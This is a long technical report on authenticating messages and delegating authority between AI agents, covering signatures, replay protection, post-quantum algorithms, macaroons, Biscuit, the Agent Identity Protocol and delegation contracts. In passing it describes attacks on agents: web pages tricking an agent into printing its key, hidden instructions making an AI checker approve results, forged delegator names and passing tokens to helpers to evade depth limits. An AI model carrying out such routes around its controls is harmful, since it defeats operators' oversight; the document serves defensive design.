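In the replay, the research agent signs the order in the table and search agent 2 carries it out. The attacker copies the order and resends it 49 times. Copies that reach search agent 2 before 10:02 pass the first six checks but fail the nonce check. Copies that reach it later fail the time check, and copies sent to search agent 3 fail the recipient check. The user therefore pays 10 cents for one search instead of $5 for fifty.

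### Why the harness has to hold the key

A model can't verify a signature by reading it. The check involves exact arithmetic on very large numbers, and a valid signature looks just like a random string of the same length. A model can run a program that does the arithmetic, but the model then still decides whether to act on the result. That is a poor arrangement. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, two models requested a protected action in more than half of the trials with an invalid proof. A "signature verified" line in the message is also worthless, since anyone can write it.

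The private key also has to stay out of the model's prompt. A model can repeat anything it reads, so an attacker could use a web page to trick the search agent into printing its key, and then sign as that agent permanently. AWS recommends keeping keys in a key service that signs messages on request, so the harness can use the key without holding a copy. AWS also recommends an alert for sudden increases in signing, which may indicate a runaway loop. If each new agent gets its task in a signed message, the alert could also give early warning that the tree of agents is growing too fast.

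An attacker who hijacks an agent can still get its harness to sign harmful text. But if the attacker can't reach the key, the signing stops when the operator shuts the agent down.

### Shared keys and public keys

A shared-key code such as HMAC can replace the signature in this procedure. It is short, at 32 bytes with SHA-256, and very fast to compute. However, anyone who can check a code can also create one, because both operations use the same secret. If the orchestrator, the research agent and twenty search agents all share a key, any search agent's harness could forge an order from the orchestrator.

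Giving each pair of agents its own key solves part of this. The research agent's harness can then attribute a valid code to the orchestrator's harness, because it did not create the code itself, but it still can't prove this to an auditor. The number of keys also grows quickly. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 agents would need 499,500 shared keys, compared with 1,000 key pairs for public-key signatures.

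AWS warns against using a single shared encryption key for all agents and recommends separate signing keys for each trust zone. Separate zone keys limit the damage from a stolen key, but they make it harder to prove which agent sent a message, which AWS also wants to do. If ten agents can sign with the same zone key, a valid signature shows only that one of the ten sent the message. To prove which one sent it, each agent needs its own key, or a signing service must authenticate the agent and fill in the sender's name itself.

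Backman and colleagues use the word "signature" for both methods, and software that confuses them can be open to a known attack. Suppose a receiver holds the orchestrator's public key and lets each message state its algorithm. An attacker computes a shared-key code using the public key as the secret and labels the message "HMAC". The receiver follows the label, computes the same code and accepts the forgery. To prevent this, step 2 compares the algorithm with the one the receiver expects for that key.

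### When a label from the harness is enough

If one harness starts every agent and delivers every message, it can identify each message's sender and attach the name itself. Agents cannot forge that name as long as they can communicate only through the harness. Signatures would add little here, because the same program would create and check them.

Within a session, Claude Code escapes forged formatting and puts a header on each sub-agent's report. According to Anthropic, the header labels any instructions or claims of approval in the report, for the parent model, as the sub-agent's own words with no authority from the user. If a report imitates the harness's tags or mentions certain permission settings, Claude Code adds a warning line at the top.

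Claude Code also checks that a name still refers to the same agent. Suppose an agent has been writing to "searcher", that agent finishes, and a new one takes the same name. When the first agent next writes to "searcher", Claude Code refuses to deliver the message and reports which agent now has the name. The sender can then choose to write to the new agent or use the old one's ID.

The model reads these labels as text, and Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion suggest that it won't always give them the right weight. Claude Code therefore enforces the most important limits outside the model. A message from another agent can't approve a pending permission request or change a sub-agent's permission settings.

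Claude Code can also pass messages between separate sessions that a user has started. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, the operating system protects sessions on one machine by letting only programs running under the same user account reach each session's inbox. This keeps out other people who use the machine, but not a malicious program that the user has installed. A sub-agent's message arrives under its session's name, and only the text identifies the sub-agent, so the label is reliable for identifying the session but less so for identifying the individual agent.

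The receiving session limits how often each sender can repeat a message, drops identical messages that arrive within a short time, and queues at most 50 messages. These rules stop two sessions from messaging each other in an endless loop. They protect against replay less well than a nonce, because an identical message that arrives after that time would get through.

Messages to a user's other machines pass through Anthropic's servers, and the user can require approval before any message is sent. A label can be trusted only if every program that carries it can be trusted, so signatures are more useful when a message passes through more programs and companies. For the market report, labels are enough if a single harness runs all three agents. The orders need signatures if the search agent belongs to another company or an auditor has to verify them later.

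### Ed25519 or ML-DSA

Many systems sign messages with Ed25519, a fast algorithm based on elliptic curves. Like the ECDSA signatures in certificates, it is vulnerable to future quantum computers. The security of ML-DSA, the main replacement that NIST, the US standards agency, has approved, rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-DSA comes in three sizes:

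| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 | ML-DSA-65 | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public key (bytes) | 32 | 1,312 | 1,952 | 2,592 |
| Signature (bytes) | 64 | 2,420 | 3,309 | 4,627 |

The signatures for the four messages in the market report would total 256 bytes with Ed25519 and 9,680 with the smallest version of ML-DSA. A signature would often be longer than the order it protects. Signature length matters little for storage, but it can cause trouble in web headers. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes about 6,200 characters when encoded as text, and many web servers reject header lines longer than about 8,000.

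Speed is less of a problem. Fast implementations of ML-DSA-44 check signatures about as quickly as Ed25519 but take several times as long to create them. Both operations usually take well under a millisecond on a server.

#### New results on lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack, found by one of its models, on the kind of structured lattice that ML-DSA uses. The attack needs a quantum computer. The computation required grows quasi-polynomially, which is only somewhat faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and much slower than cryptographers had expected.

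The attack does not make ML-DSA practical to break. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far out of reach. The new method gains its advantage as each component of the lattice grows, but ML-DSA increases security by adding more components of the same size. For ordinary computers, Anthropic found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system.

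CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, though it isn't clear whether improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and designing systems so that operators can replace an algorithm quickly. In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition.

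#### Warnings about cryptography in current use

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected systems or make clear whether they were referring to Anthropic's lattice results. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. That would include Ed25519. But experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

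The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an article in The Record, reports that the agency left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance and suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. It also reports that a presidential order from June requires the most important systems to adopt post-quantum signatures by 2031. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, backed the call for a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

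#### Short-lived messages and long-lived records

A search order that expires in two minutes is safe from a future quantum computer, because every harness will reject the order as out of date by the time anyone can forge it. Similarly, a private key that expires after an hour is safe from an attacker who needs a week to work it out. Ed25519 therefore still seems reasonable for messages between short-lived agents, provided that the operator can replace the algorithm quickly.

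An expiry time gives no protection once someone can break a key while it is still in use, because they can sign a new order with the current time. The undisclosed discoveries make it harder to judge how far off that is. The key that signs the agents' certificates is the most urgent one to replace, because it may stay in use for years and anyone who broke it could create valid certificates for any number of false agents.

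Records are different because people have to trust them long after the work is done. Suppose a company keeps the orchestrator's signed orders for ten years to show who authorised each purchase. If someone can break Ed25519 in 2034, they can sign a false order dated 2026 that looks genuine. A company can prevent this by signing records with a post-quantum algorithm from the start. For existing records, it can use the new algorithm to sign each message together with its old signature, but it has to do this before anyone can break Ed25519.

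CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine algorithms based on different mathematics. A record could carry both an Ed25519 and an ML-DSA-87 signature, totaling 4,691 bytes. The receiver must require both to be valid, because if either is enough, a forger only has to break the weaker one. For records that need to last for decades, ML-DSA could be paired with SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, whose security depends only on hash functions. Its smallest signature takes 7,856 bytes and is slow to create, which is acceptable for a few important records but not for every search order.

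Shared-key codes such as HMAC do not depend on elliptic curves or lattices, and known quantum attacks on them are of little practical use with 256-bit keys. They remain suitable for short-lived messages between two harnesses that trust each other, as long as the harnesses exchange the shared key in a way that resists quantum attacks.

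## Delegation tokens that can only be narrowed

A valid signature on the research agent's order shows who sent it, but the receiver also needs evidence that the research agent may request a paid search. The sender can supply that evidence by attaching a delegation token, a signed credential that carries limited authority from one agent to another. In the market report, the user gives the orchestrator a token that covers every tool and up to $5 of spending. The research agent should receive a token for searching and browsing that allows up to 50 cents, and the search agent should receive one for searching only that allows up to 10 cents. Narrowing authority at each step so that a child never holds more than its parent is called attenuation.

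A service could instead keep a list of agents and their permissions, but someone would have to add an entry at every service even for a search agent that exists for two minutes. Subramanian and Sengupta argue that tokens scale better when agents are short-lived, because each agent brings its own evidence.

Three older designs show the main ways to build such a token:

| | OAuth token exchange | Macaroons | Biscuit |
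|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the token | An authorization server | Any holder | Any holder |
| What protects the restrictions | The server's signature or records | A chain of HMAC codes | A chain of signatures |
| Who can verify the token | Services that trust the server | The service that issued it | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| Server needed for each delegation | Yes | No | No |

### Asking a server for each new token

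OAuth is the standard behind most buttons that let one application use a person's account at another. The person approves the access, and an authorization server gives the application a token to present to the service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, extend this so that a program can trade one token for another. In the market report, the exchange could run as follows:

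1. The research agent's harness sends the server its own token, a second token that identifies the search agent, and a list of permissions for the new token.
2. The server checks both tokens and applies its own policy. The first token can include a field that names who may act for the user.
3. The server issues a new token for the search agent, perhaps with a lifetime of one minute, as in one of the standard's examples.
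4. The search agent presents the new token to the search service, which checks the server's signature or asks the server whether the token is valid.

The search agent can't remove a restriction, because any edit would invalidate the signature. It can't add one by itself either, so the server has to be reachable every time an agent delegates. Every delegation goes through the server, which can refuse it, so the server is a good place to enforce a company's rules.

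The standard lets a server issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to, so narrowing depends entirely on the server's policy. The new token also has no lasting link to the old one, so if an administrator cancels the research agent's token, the search agent's token may keep working. And if the server doesn't authenticate the program that makes the request, a thief can exchange one stolen token for several others.

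The server also decides what the new token reveals about its history. It can issue a token that names only the user, so the search service can't tell that an agent is acting. Or it can name the search agent as the current actor and list the research agent and the orchestrator as earlier ones. Under the standard, the earlier actors are "informational only", and services must not use them to decide on access. A file server therefore can't refuse a request on the ground that it passed through an untrusted agent.

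Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for validating such a path. They propose six formats for it and distinguish chains that the parties only declare from chains that a service can verify. The list of earlier actors is a record of the original chain whenever the server includes it, so Prakash's claim that token exchange leaves no such record is too strong.

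### Restrictions chained by HMAC

Macaroons let any holder narrow a token without contacting a server. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed them for cloud services, as a replacement for the cookies that keep people logged in. Suppose that a paid search service issues one to the orchestrator, using a secret key K that only the service knows. The service computes a code from K and an identifier, and each later holder computes a new code from the previous one:

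s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "spend at most 50 cents")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "spend at most 10 cents")

The general rule is sᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sᵢ, restriction). The orchestrator holds s₀. It computes s₁ and gives the research agent the identifier, the first restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The research agent does the same for the search agent, which receives the identifier, both restrictions and s₂.

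To remove the 10-cent restriction, the search agent would need s₁, the secret key that the research agent used to compute s₂, and nobody can feasibly work out an HMAC key from the HMAC's output. The search agent can easily add a restriction, because it can use s₂ as the key for the next step. If it added "spend at most $100", the 10-cent ceiling would still apply, because the service requires every restriction to hold.

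Requiring every restriction to hold also makes verification simpler, because the service only needs to check the request against each one. A system that instead compares each token's permissions with its parent's has to determine which is narrower, and Subramanian and Sengupta note that the answer depends on the domain. For example, "read the quarterly summary" may or may not fall within "read the sales files", depending on where the company stores its summaries.

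The service verifies a macaroon by recomputing the whole chain from K and comparing the result with the final code. Anyone else would need K to do this, and could then also create a macaroon with no restrictions. That limits how useful macaroons are between agents. When the search agent receives an order with a macaroon attached, its harness can't check whether the macaroon is genuine before starting work. It finds out only when the search service accepts or rejects the macaroon.

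A macaroon can also require confirmation from another party. The orchestrator might add the restriction "valid only if the company's job server confirms that someone still wants this report". To do this, the orchestrator creates a fresh key and includes two encrypted copies of it, one for the job server and one encrypted with the macaroon's current code so that the search service can recover it. The job server uses the key to issue a confirmation, which is a short-lived macaroon, and the search service uses the key to check it. The two servers need no other connection. The company can then stop the work by having the job server withhold confirmations, but the job server has to be reachable for the work to continue.

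Before sending a confirmation, the holder combines the confirmation's code with the main macaroon's, so that a dishonest service that receives the confirmation can't use it for its own requests. Birgisson and colleagues cite proofs by Adriana López-Alt that three versions of the construction are secure.

Speed was a main reason for using HMAC. On a server of the time, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, an RSA public-key signature took 458, and generating an RSA key pair took 54,000. Birgisson and colleagues sketched a public-key version in which every holder creates a new key pair, but they considered key generation too slow for wide use. Ed25519 has largely removed this obstacle because its keys are very quick to generate.

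### Signed blocks that anyone can check

Biscuit follows the same idea with Ed25519 signatures instead of HMAC. The specification, *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*, defines a token as a list of blocks. Each block contains data and the public key for checking the next block. If skᵢ and pkᵢ are the private and public keys for block i, its signature is

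sigᵢ = Sign(skᵢ, dataᵢ + pkᵢ₊₁)

where + means joining the two together. (The full formula also includes a label for the signature algorithm.) The procedure is as follows:

1. The issuer writes the rights in block 0 and generates a random key pair, sk₁ and pk₁. It signs the block with its long-term private key, sk₀.
2. The issuer sends the block, the signature and sk₁ to the first holder.
3. To narrow the token, the holder writes restrictions in block 1, generates another random pair, sk₂ and pk₂, and signs the block with sk₁. It passes on both blocks with sk₂, but leaves out sk₁.
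4. A verifier uses the issuer's public key, pk₀, to check block 0. It takes pk₁ from that block to check block 1, and continues to the end. It then checks that the private key in the token matches the last public key.

Suppose the search agent's token has blocks 0, 1 and 2, and includes sk₃. If the search agent cuts off block 2, the shortened token needs sk₂ to pass the last check, which the research agent never handed over. Editing a block also fails, because its signature no longer matches.

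Signatures protect the existing blocks, but they don't stop a holder from adding a block that grants extra rights. Biscuit prevents this with Datalog, a simple logic language in which the blocks state facts and conditions. Suppose block 0 states that the holder may search the web, and the search agent adds a block stating that it may read the sales files. By default, a service's rules consider only its own facts and those in block 0, so they ignore the new one. The documentation for *biscuit-haskell*, one of Biscuit's software libraries, explains that the issuer's key doesn't authenticate added blocks, and that the Datalog evaluation ensures they can only restrict rights. A verifier that checked every signature but evaluated the rules wrongly could still accept too much authority.

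Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify a Biscuit token, so the search agent's harness can check the research agent's authority before work starts, without contacting a server.

A holder can also seal a token by replacing its last private key with a signature made with that key, so that nobody can add another block. The research agent might seal the search agent's token because a 10-cent search shouldn't need further delegation. But sealing doesn't prevent copying, so the search agent could still give a helper the whole token. Biscuit tokens and macaroons are bearer tokens, so they normally work for anyone who has a copy. Birgisson and colleagues describe a restriction that requires the holder to present a message signed with a specific private key, so a stolen copy is useless by itself.

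Post-quantum signatures would make Biscuit's chain much larger. Each block needs a public key and a signature, which together take 96 bytes with Ed25519 and 3,732 with the smallest version of ML-DSA. The search agent's three blocks would then exceed 11,000 bytes, too long for a header line on many web servers. Macaroons avoid this problem because they use only HMAC.

### From users to AI agents

In 2025, South and colleagues argued for authenticated delegation from users to AI agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) groups this with proposals that use identity protocols to link users, agents and permissions. Later designs add credentials whose permissions agents can narrow when they pass them on. CAPMAS, for example, chooses permissions by comparing their meaning with the task, then puts them in macaroons, which are credentials of this kind.

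Zhou and Zhang note that a language model may be making that choice. The cryptography stops the search agent from exceeding the permissions it was given, but it doesn't stop the research agent from granting more than the search agent needs. If the model wrongly treats the sales files as necessary for a web search, it can issue a valid token for them. Permissions also have to be separate enough to narrow. For example, a token should list access to a document separately from permission to send it to an outside service.

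Subramanian and Sengupta give an example in which authority changes as the work progresses. A user gives a travel agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris, and Atlas gives a flight agent $1,500. At first, the tokens allow the agents only to hold seats and rooms. When the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes these tokens and issues new ones that allow payment and set more exact amounts. An agent hijacked during planning could hold the wrong flight but not pay for it.

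UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks) is another format for passing authority along a chain. According to Prakash, it nests signed JWTs inside one another and identifies the parties by DIDs. Prakash objects that the tokens grow with the square of the number of delegations and that their permissions can't express budgets or time limits.

Prakash was presenting a rival protocol and did not measure UCAN's size. Prakash also wrongly claims in the same comparison that macaroons' restrictions can't express time limits, though Birgisson and colleagues' examples include expiry times. Prakash's protocol is the only one of the eleven approaches compared that meets all seven criteria, but Prakash chose the criteria and designed the protocol to meet them.

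### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) has two token formats. The compact format is a signed JWT for a single step, such as an agent calling a tool. It lists the issuer, the recipient, the permitted actions, a budget, a maximum depth and an expiry time. The recipient can't narrow it, because any change would break the signature. The chained format is a Biscuit token for longer chains, and moving to it from the compact format requires a new token.

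Prakash illustrates the chained format with the same budgets as the market report:

| Block | Signer, according to Prakash | Recipient | Permitted actions | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user or the user's system | Orchestrator | All tools and delegation, to a depth of 3 | $5.00 |
| 1 | Orchestrator | Research agent | Search and browse | $0.50 |
| 2 | Research agent | Search agent | Search | $0.10 |

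The search agent can add a final block that records its result and cost. Six rules govern the chain:

1. Each block may only narrow the permissions, budget and lifetime that its parent granted.
2. Block 0 sets the maximum number of delegation blocks, three by default.
3. Every delegation block must include a text that gives the purpose of the delegation, and verifiers must reject a token in which this text is empty.
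4. When an orchestrator creates a short-lived sub-agent, it generates a key pair for it, uses the public key as its name and gives it a narrower token that usually expires within minutes.
5. A long-lived agent can replace its key by publishing the old and new keys for an overlapping period. An agent named after its key can't do this, because a new key would be a new identity.
6. Tokens should last less than an hour, because the first version of AIP has no working system for revoking them.

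Most users don't need to write any Datalog. AIP's simplest profile generates four fixed conditions from a list of tools, a budget, a depth and an expiry time. A more advanced profile allows complex rules, but an attacker could write rules that take the verifier a very long time to evaluate. AIP therefore stops evaluating after 1,000 rounds, and Prakash recommends the simple profile by default.

The budgets in these blocks are upper limits on spending. When an agent uses a token, the verifier checks that the stated budget isn't negative, but it doesn't add up what the agent has already spent. Prakash leaves that to the software that runs the agents, so enforcing the limits still requires a record of spending.

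Verification also depends on the first key. If block 0 names a signer by its web domain, the verifier has to fetch the public key from that domain unless it already has a copy. The verifier also needs a reason to accept that signer's authority. Subramanian and Sengupta point out that a bank, for example, would need to register the user's public key before it could recognise a token signed by the user. For the sales files, the company's file server would need a rule that the user may grant access to them.

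### AIP's speed and size

In Prakash's tests on an Apple M3 Max, a compact token was 356 bytes long and took 0.049 milliseconds to verify in Rust and 0.189 in Python. A chained token with two delegation blocks, as in the market report, was 1,172 bytes long and took 0.248 milliseconds to verify in Python, compared with 1,316 bytes and 0.403 milliseconds in Rust. The first delegation block added 388 to 420 bytes, and each later one added about 340 to 380. Even with five delegation blocks, tokens stayed below 2,500 bytes and took less than one millisecond to verify.

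Prakash measured AIP's overhead at 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time, in only ten runs of an orchestrator and a specialist agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the conclusion that the overhead is small doesn't depend on a precise estimate. If the model calls became a hundred times faster, AIP would still take up only about 8% of the total time.

The more important limitation is that everything ran on one machine, so the results leave out the time needed to fetch a key from a distant website. A single 100-millisecond request would take more than 40 times as long as the rest of the protocol, although a verifier that stored the key would rarely need to repeat the request.

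### Six hundred attacks of six kinds

Prakash tested six attacks 100 times each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while plain signed JWTs stopped 400 and a system without signatures stopped none.

| Attack | AIP | Plain JWT |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with permission to search tries to send email | Rejected | Rejected |
| An agent delegates a second time when the maximum depth is one | Rejected | Accepted |
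| An agent presents a token that expired a minute ago | Rejected | Rejected |
| The verifier checks a token against an unrelated public key | Rejected | Rejected |
| An agent delegates without giving a purpose | Rejected | Accepted |
| An attacker changes one character of a token | Rejected | Rejected |

These results show that the software follows its rules in six cases. Each test has a fixed correct answer, so repeating it 100 times adds little. The results are much weaker evidence of how the software handles attackers who look for gaps between the rules, because each attack tested breaks a rule that AIP explicitly checks.

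The comparison with plain JWTs has a similar problem. Plain JWTs missed two attacks because they have no standard fields for depth or purpose, but a developer could add those fields and require services to check them. AIP's own compact format is a JWT with a depth field. An agent can also satisfy the purpose rule dishonestly just by writing "research" in every block.

Prakash acknowledges that AIP doesn't prevent replay during a token's lifetime, and relies on TLS and nonces to prevent it. A nonce in a signed order helps only if the service also checks that the agent named in the token signed the order. Prakash's step-by-step example doesn't include this check. Subramanian and Sengupta's design lets a service require the agent to prove that it holds the key named in the token.

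Without that check, agents can also get around the depth limit. An agent at the maximum depth can't add another delegation block, but it can give its token unchanged to a helper. The service then counts the same number of blocks, although the chain of agents is one level longer.

### Whether a block proves who delegated

An ordinary Biscuit block doesn't prove which agent added it. Prakash writes that each agent signs its delegation block with its own key, which would prove that the orchestrator delegated to the research agent and the research agent to the search agent. But the private key that signs an ordinary block comes with the token, and the Eclipse Foundation's Biscuit library for Rust generates a new random key pair each time a holder adds a block. The signature shows only that whoever added the block had the token. The delegator's name is part of the block's text, and the holder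 can write any name there.

Biscuit has a stronger option, the third-party block, which carries a second signature from an outside key. That signature covers the block's content and the previous block's public key, so nobody can move the block to a different token. A service can then require a particular fact to come from a particular signer. A code example in *biscuit-auth 6.0.0*, the Rust library version that AIP uses, accepts a fact only from a block signed with a named key. Block 0 could require the finance department's signature before any agent emails the finished market report.

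Prakash's description is therefore correct if AIP adds every delegation as a third-party block and checks that the outside key belongs to the named delegator, but wrong if AIP uses the library's ordinary function for adding blocks. The six attacks don't test this, because none involves an agent adding a valid block that names a false delegator.

A false name can mislead an investigation, even though added blocks can only restrict an agent's authority. Suppose someone steals the research agent's token, adds a block that names the orchestrator as delegator, and uses the token to run searches. In the log, it would look as if the orchestrator had ordered them. A company that needs to know who delegated should require the second signature on every block, which adds 96 bytes per block with Ed25519 if the block includes the signer's public key.

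Even the second signature may not identify a short-lived sub-agent, because under AIP's fourth rule the parent generates the child's key pair and could keep a copy of the private key.

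## Delegation contracts from signing to revocation

A delegation token shows what an agent may do, but not what result it owes. A delegation contract adds that. It is a signed record of who handed what task to whom, with which limits and what result was due. In the market report, the orchestrator's contract with the research agent could have these terms:

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Parties | The orchestrator and research agent 1 |
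| Task | Find last year's sales of the five largest firms |
| Permitted tools | Web search and browsing |
| Budget | 50 cents |
| Deadline | 10:30, half an hour after the start |
| Result due | Five figures, each with its currency, year, source page and a quoted sentence |
| Who checks it | The orchestrator's harness |
| Passing the work on | Searches only, one level down |

Ye and Tan's unsigned contracts cover much of the same ground.

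*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes contracts that protect both sides. The agent that takes the job would get compensation if the other party cancels and could renegotiate if circumstances change. The paper also suggests limiting which permissions an agent may hand out, because an agent can be good at searching the web without being able to judge which other agents to trust. The researchers did not build or test the framework.

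### Results that someone can check

Under the framework's central safety rule, "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent splits the task further until an available method, such as an automated test, can check each piece. *DelegateEval* (2026) concludes that whoever splits up a task must also decide in advance how to show that each part is complete.

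"Describe the competition" fails this rule because no test could settle whether the research agent had done it. The task in the table passes because an ordinary program can open each source page and confirm that it contains the quoted sentence and the figure.

The rule of splitting work until every piece is checkable conflicts with limits on spawning. If each piece goes to a new agent, the splitting makes the tree wider and deeper, and a depth limit may stop it too early. The orchestrator then has to do the remaining piece itself or ask a person. Checking each piece also doesn't guarantee that the combined result is sound. Five accurate figures are misleading side by side if two are in different currencies. And some qualities, such as whether the report is persuasive, stay subjective however finely an agent divides the work. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to set the criteria for such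 tasks and give repeated feedback.

They also accept that negotiating and checking a contract can cost more than a small task is worth. Negotiating a contract for a 10-cent search isn't worthwhile, but using a standard form that the harness fills in and checks automatically can be.

The credentials issued under a contract must also preserve its terms. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and delivers something else to Bob. To prevent this, the credentials and checks must in practice allow only what the user approved. If the mail service can't enforce a limit on recipients, other software has to do so before the request reaches it.

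### Proof that a person authorised the work

The research agent's contract comes from the orchestrator, so it doesn't show that any person wanted a market report. Two proposed protocols supply that evidence in different ways.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a token that records a person's approval and each later handover. The token includes the person's name, the purpose in ordinary language, the class of data involved, whether the agents may send data over the network, an expiry time and the current session. It can also list permitted tools and cap the number of handovers. A signature covers all of these fields. Each agent that takes on work then adds a "hop" with its name, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on each hop covers the original signature and every earlier hop.

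A verifier needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time. It checks the version, expiry time, original signature, hop order, hop signatures, hop count and session. Dalugoda reports that verifying a ten-hop chain takes under 2 milliseconds.

In the first version, the issuer's key signs every hop, so the signature shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the named agent produced it. This also undermines the protocol's aim of working offline, because agents must either contact the issuer to add a hop or hold the issuer's key, which would let any of them forge a person's approval. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in the next version.

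Separate keys would not stop an agent from hiding the most recent handover by removing the last hop from the chain. No later signature covers that hop, so the shortened chain passes all seven checks. Dalugoda's claim that removing any hop makes verification fail is therefore wrong for the last hop.

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, has users sign with their own private keys. The signed receipt contains:

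- allowed and denied actions, each written as an operation and a resource, with no natural language
- prohibitions that the company running the agent can't override
- a time window
- a hash of that company's instructions to the agent

The receipt goes into an append-only log. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can insert or delete entries without detection. The agent may not act until the log confirms the receipt with a trusted timestamp. If the company later changes its instructions, their hash no longer matches and the agent has to stop.

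To delegate, the orchestrator creates a sub-receipt that lists the orchestrator's own receipt as its parent. The sub-receipt must permit strictly less than the parent, deny every action the parent denies, and fit within the parent's time window. The recommended maximum delegation depth is three.

The published procedure has a gap at this step. The verifier checks the orchestrator's signature only if the sub-receipt includes one, and it uses the key in the parent receipt. If the parent is the user's original receipt, that key is the user's, so an orchestrator that signs with its own key fails the check. A stranger could write a sub-receipt under a genuine parent, omit the signature to skip this check, and pass all the others. A verifier therefore needs its own rule about whose keys may sign sub-receipts.

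| | HDP | Delegation Receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Key that signs the approval | The issuer's | The user's |
| Form of the permissions | Structured fields and a purpose in free text | Structured fields only |
| Added at each handover | A hop in the same token | A narrower sub-receipt |
| Who enforces the limits | Other software | The verifier, before every action |
| Source of the time | The issuer's clock | An independent timestamp service |
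| Early revocation | None | A signed entry in the log |

An auditor can check an HDP token or a Delegation Receipt offline. The HDP token will have expired, so the auditor has to check it against the time of the action instead of the current time, and must trust the issuer's clock for that time. For a Delegation Receipt, the auditor needs copies of the parent receipts and the log's proofs, and can't learn offline of a revocation that is missing from those copies.

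Users rarely know in advance which permissions an agent needs, so Nelson's protocol first runs the agent in a sandbox with made-up data while software records every operation it attempts. The user then reviews a plain-language summary and signs only what they approve. A trial run can miss operations that the agent needs only occasionally. A guided mode approves the listed operations automatically, so a receipt made that way is weak evidence that anyone considered its terms.

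Dalugoda and Nelson state in *Individual Submission* that both protocols are individual submissions to the IETF, which sets internet standards. Anyone can make such a submission.

Online payments use a narrower contract, the signed mandate. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, a user can approve an exact basket and price, or set limits for a purchase the agent will make later. Prakash mentions a similar proposal from Mastercard called Verifiable Intent. Mandates suit purchases because software can check the price and seller exactly, which it can't do for a request like "a good market report".

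### Three kinds of completion record

When the research agent finishes, it can add a completion record to its token. In Prakash's protocol, the record holds a hash of the result, a status, the cost and the number of text tokens used. There are three levels of evidence:

| Record | What it shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | The agent claimed to have finished and committed to one exact result | The result may be false, incomplete or empty |
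| Countersigned by the delegator | The delegator accepted the result | The delegator may have checked badly or not at all |
| Attested by a third party | Someone outside the job accepted the result | The outsider may share the agent's blind spots |

Prakash's example shows that the lowest level proves little. It records a completed search that cost 3 cents, and the hash of its result begins with e3b0c4, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The value is probably a placeholder, but a real agent could sign the same record after finding nothing. The record still prevents the agent from later substituting a different result. Like a delegation block, the record needs a signature from the agent's own key to prove who added it.

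A countersignature's value as evidence depends on the check behind it. If the orchestrator's harness confirmed that all five quotations appear on their source pages, the countersignature is good evidence that the research agent didn't invent them. If a model only read the findings and approved them, instructions hidden in the findings could have caused it to approve. Tomašev and colleagues list this attack on AI checkers as a threat.

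Outsiders can check a result in several ways. An auditor or human expert can review it. Several agents can judge it independently, with a reward for those who side with the majority, although agents that run the same model may make the same mistake. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program ran correctly on some data without revealing the data. None of these methods helps if the source is wrong, for example if the agents correctly copied a wrong sales figure from a web page.

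The orchestrator has no contract with the search agent, so Tomašev and colleagues make the research agent responsible for checking the search agent's work. The research agent sends the orchestrator its own result along with the search agent's signed statement. That statement shows only what the search agent delivered, so the research agent should sign a separate record of its check, including the method. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a trusted third party certify how such intermediaries monitor their sub-agents.

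Their framework holds payment in escrow and treats a job as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period. Both sides put up a deposit, and a panel decides disputes that software can't resolve. That could work for an expensive contract between companies, but for a 50-cent job the panel would cost far more than the work.

### How long a revoked credential keeps working

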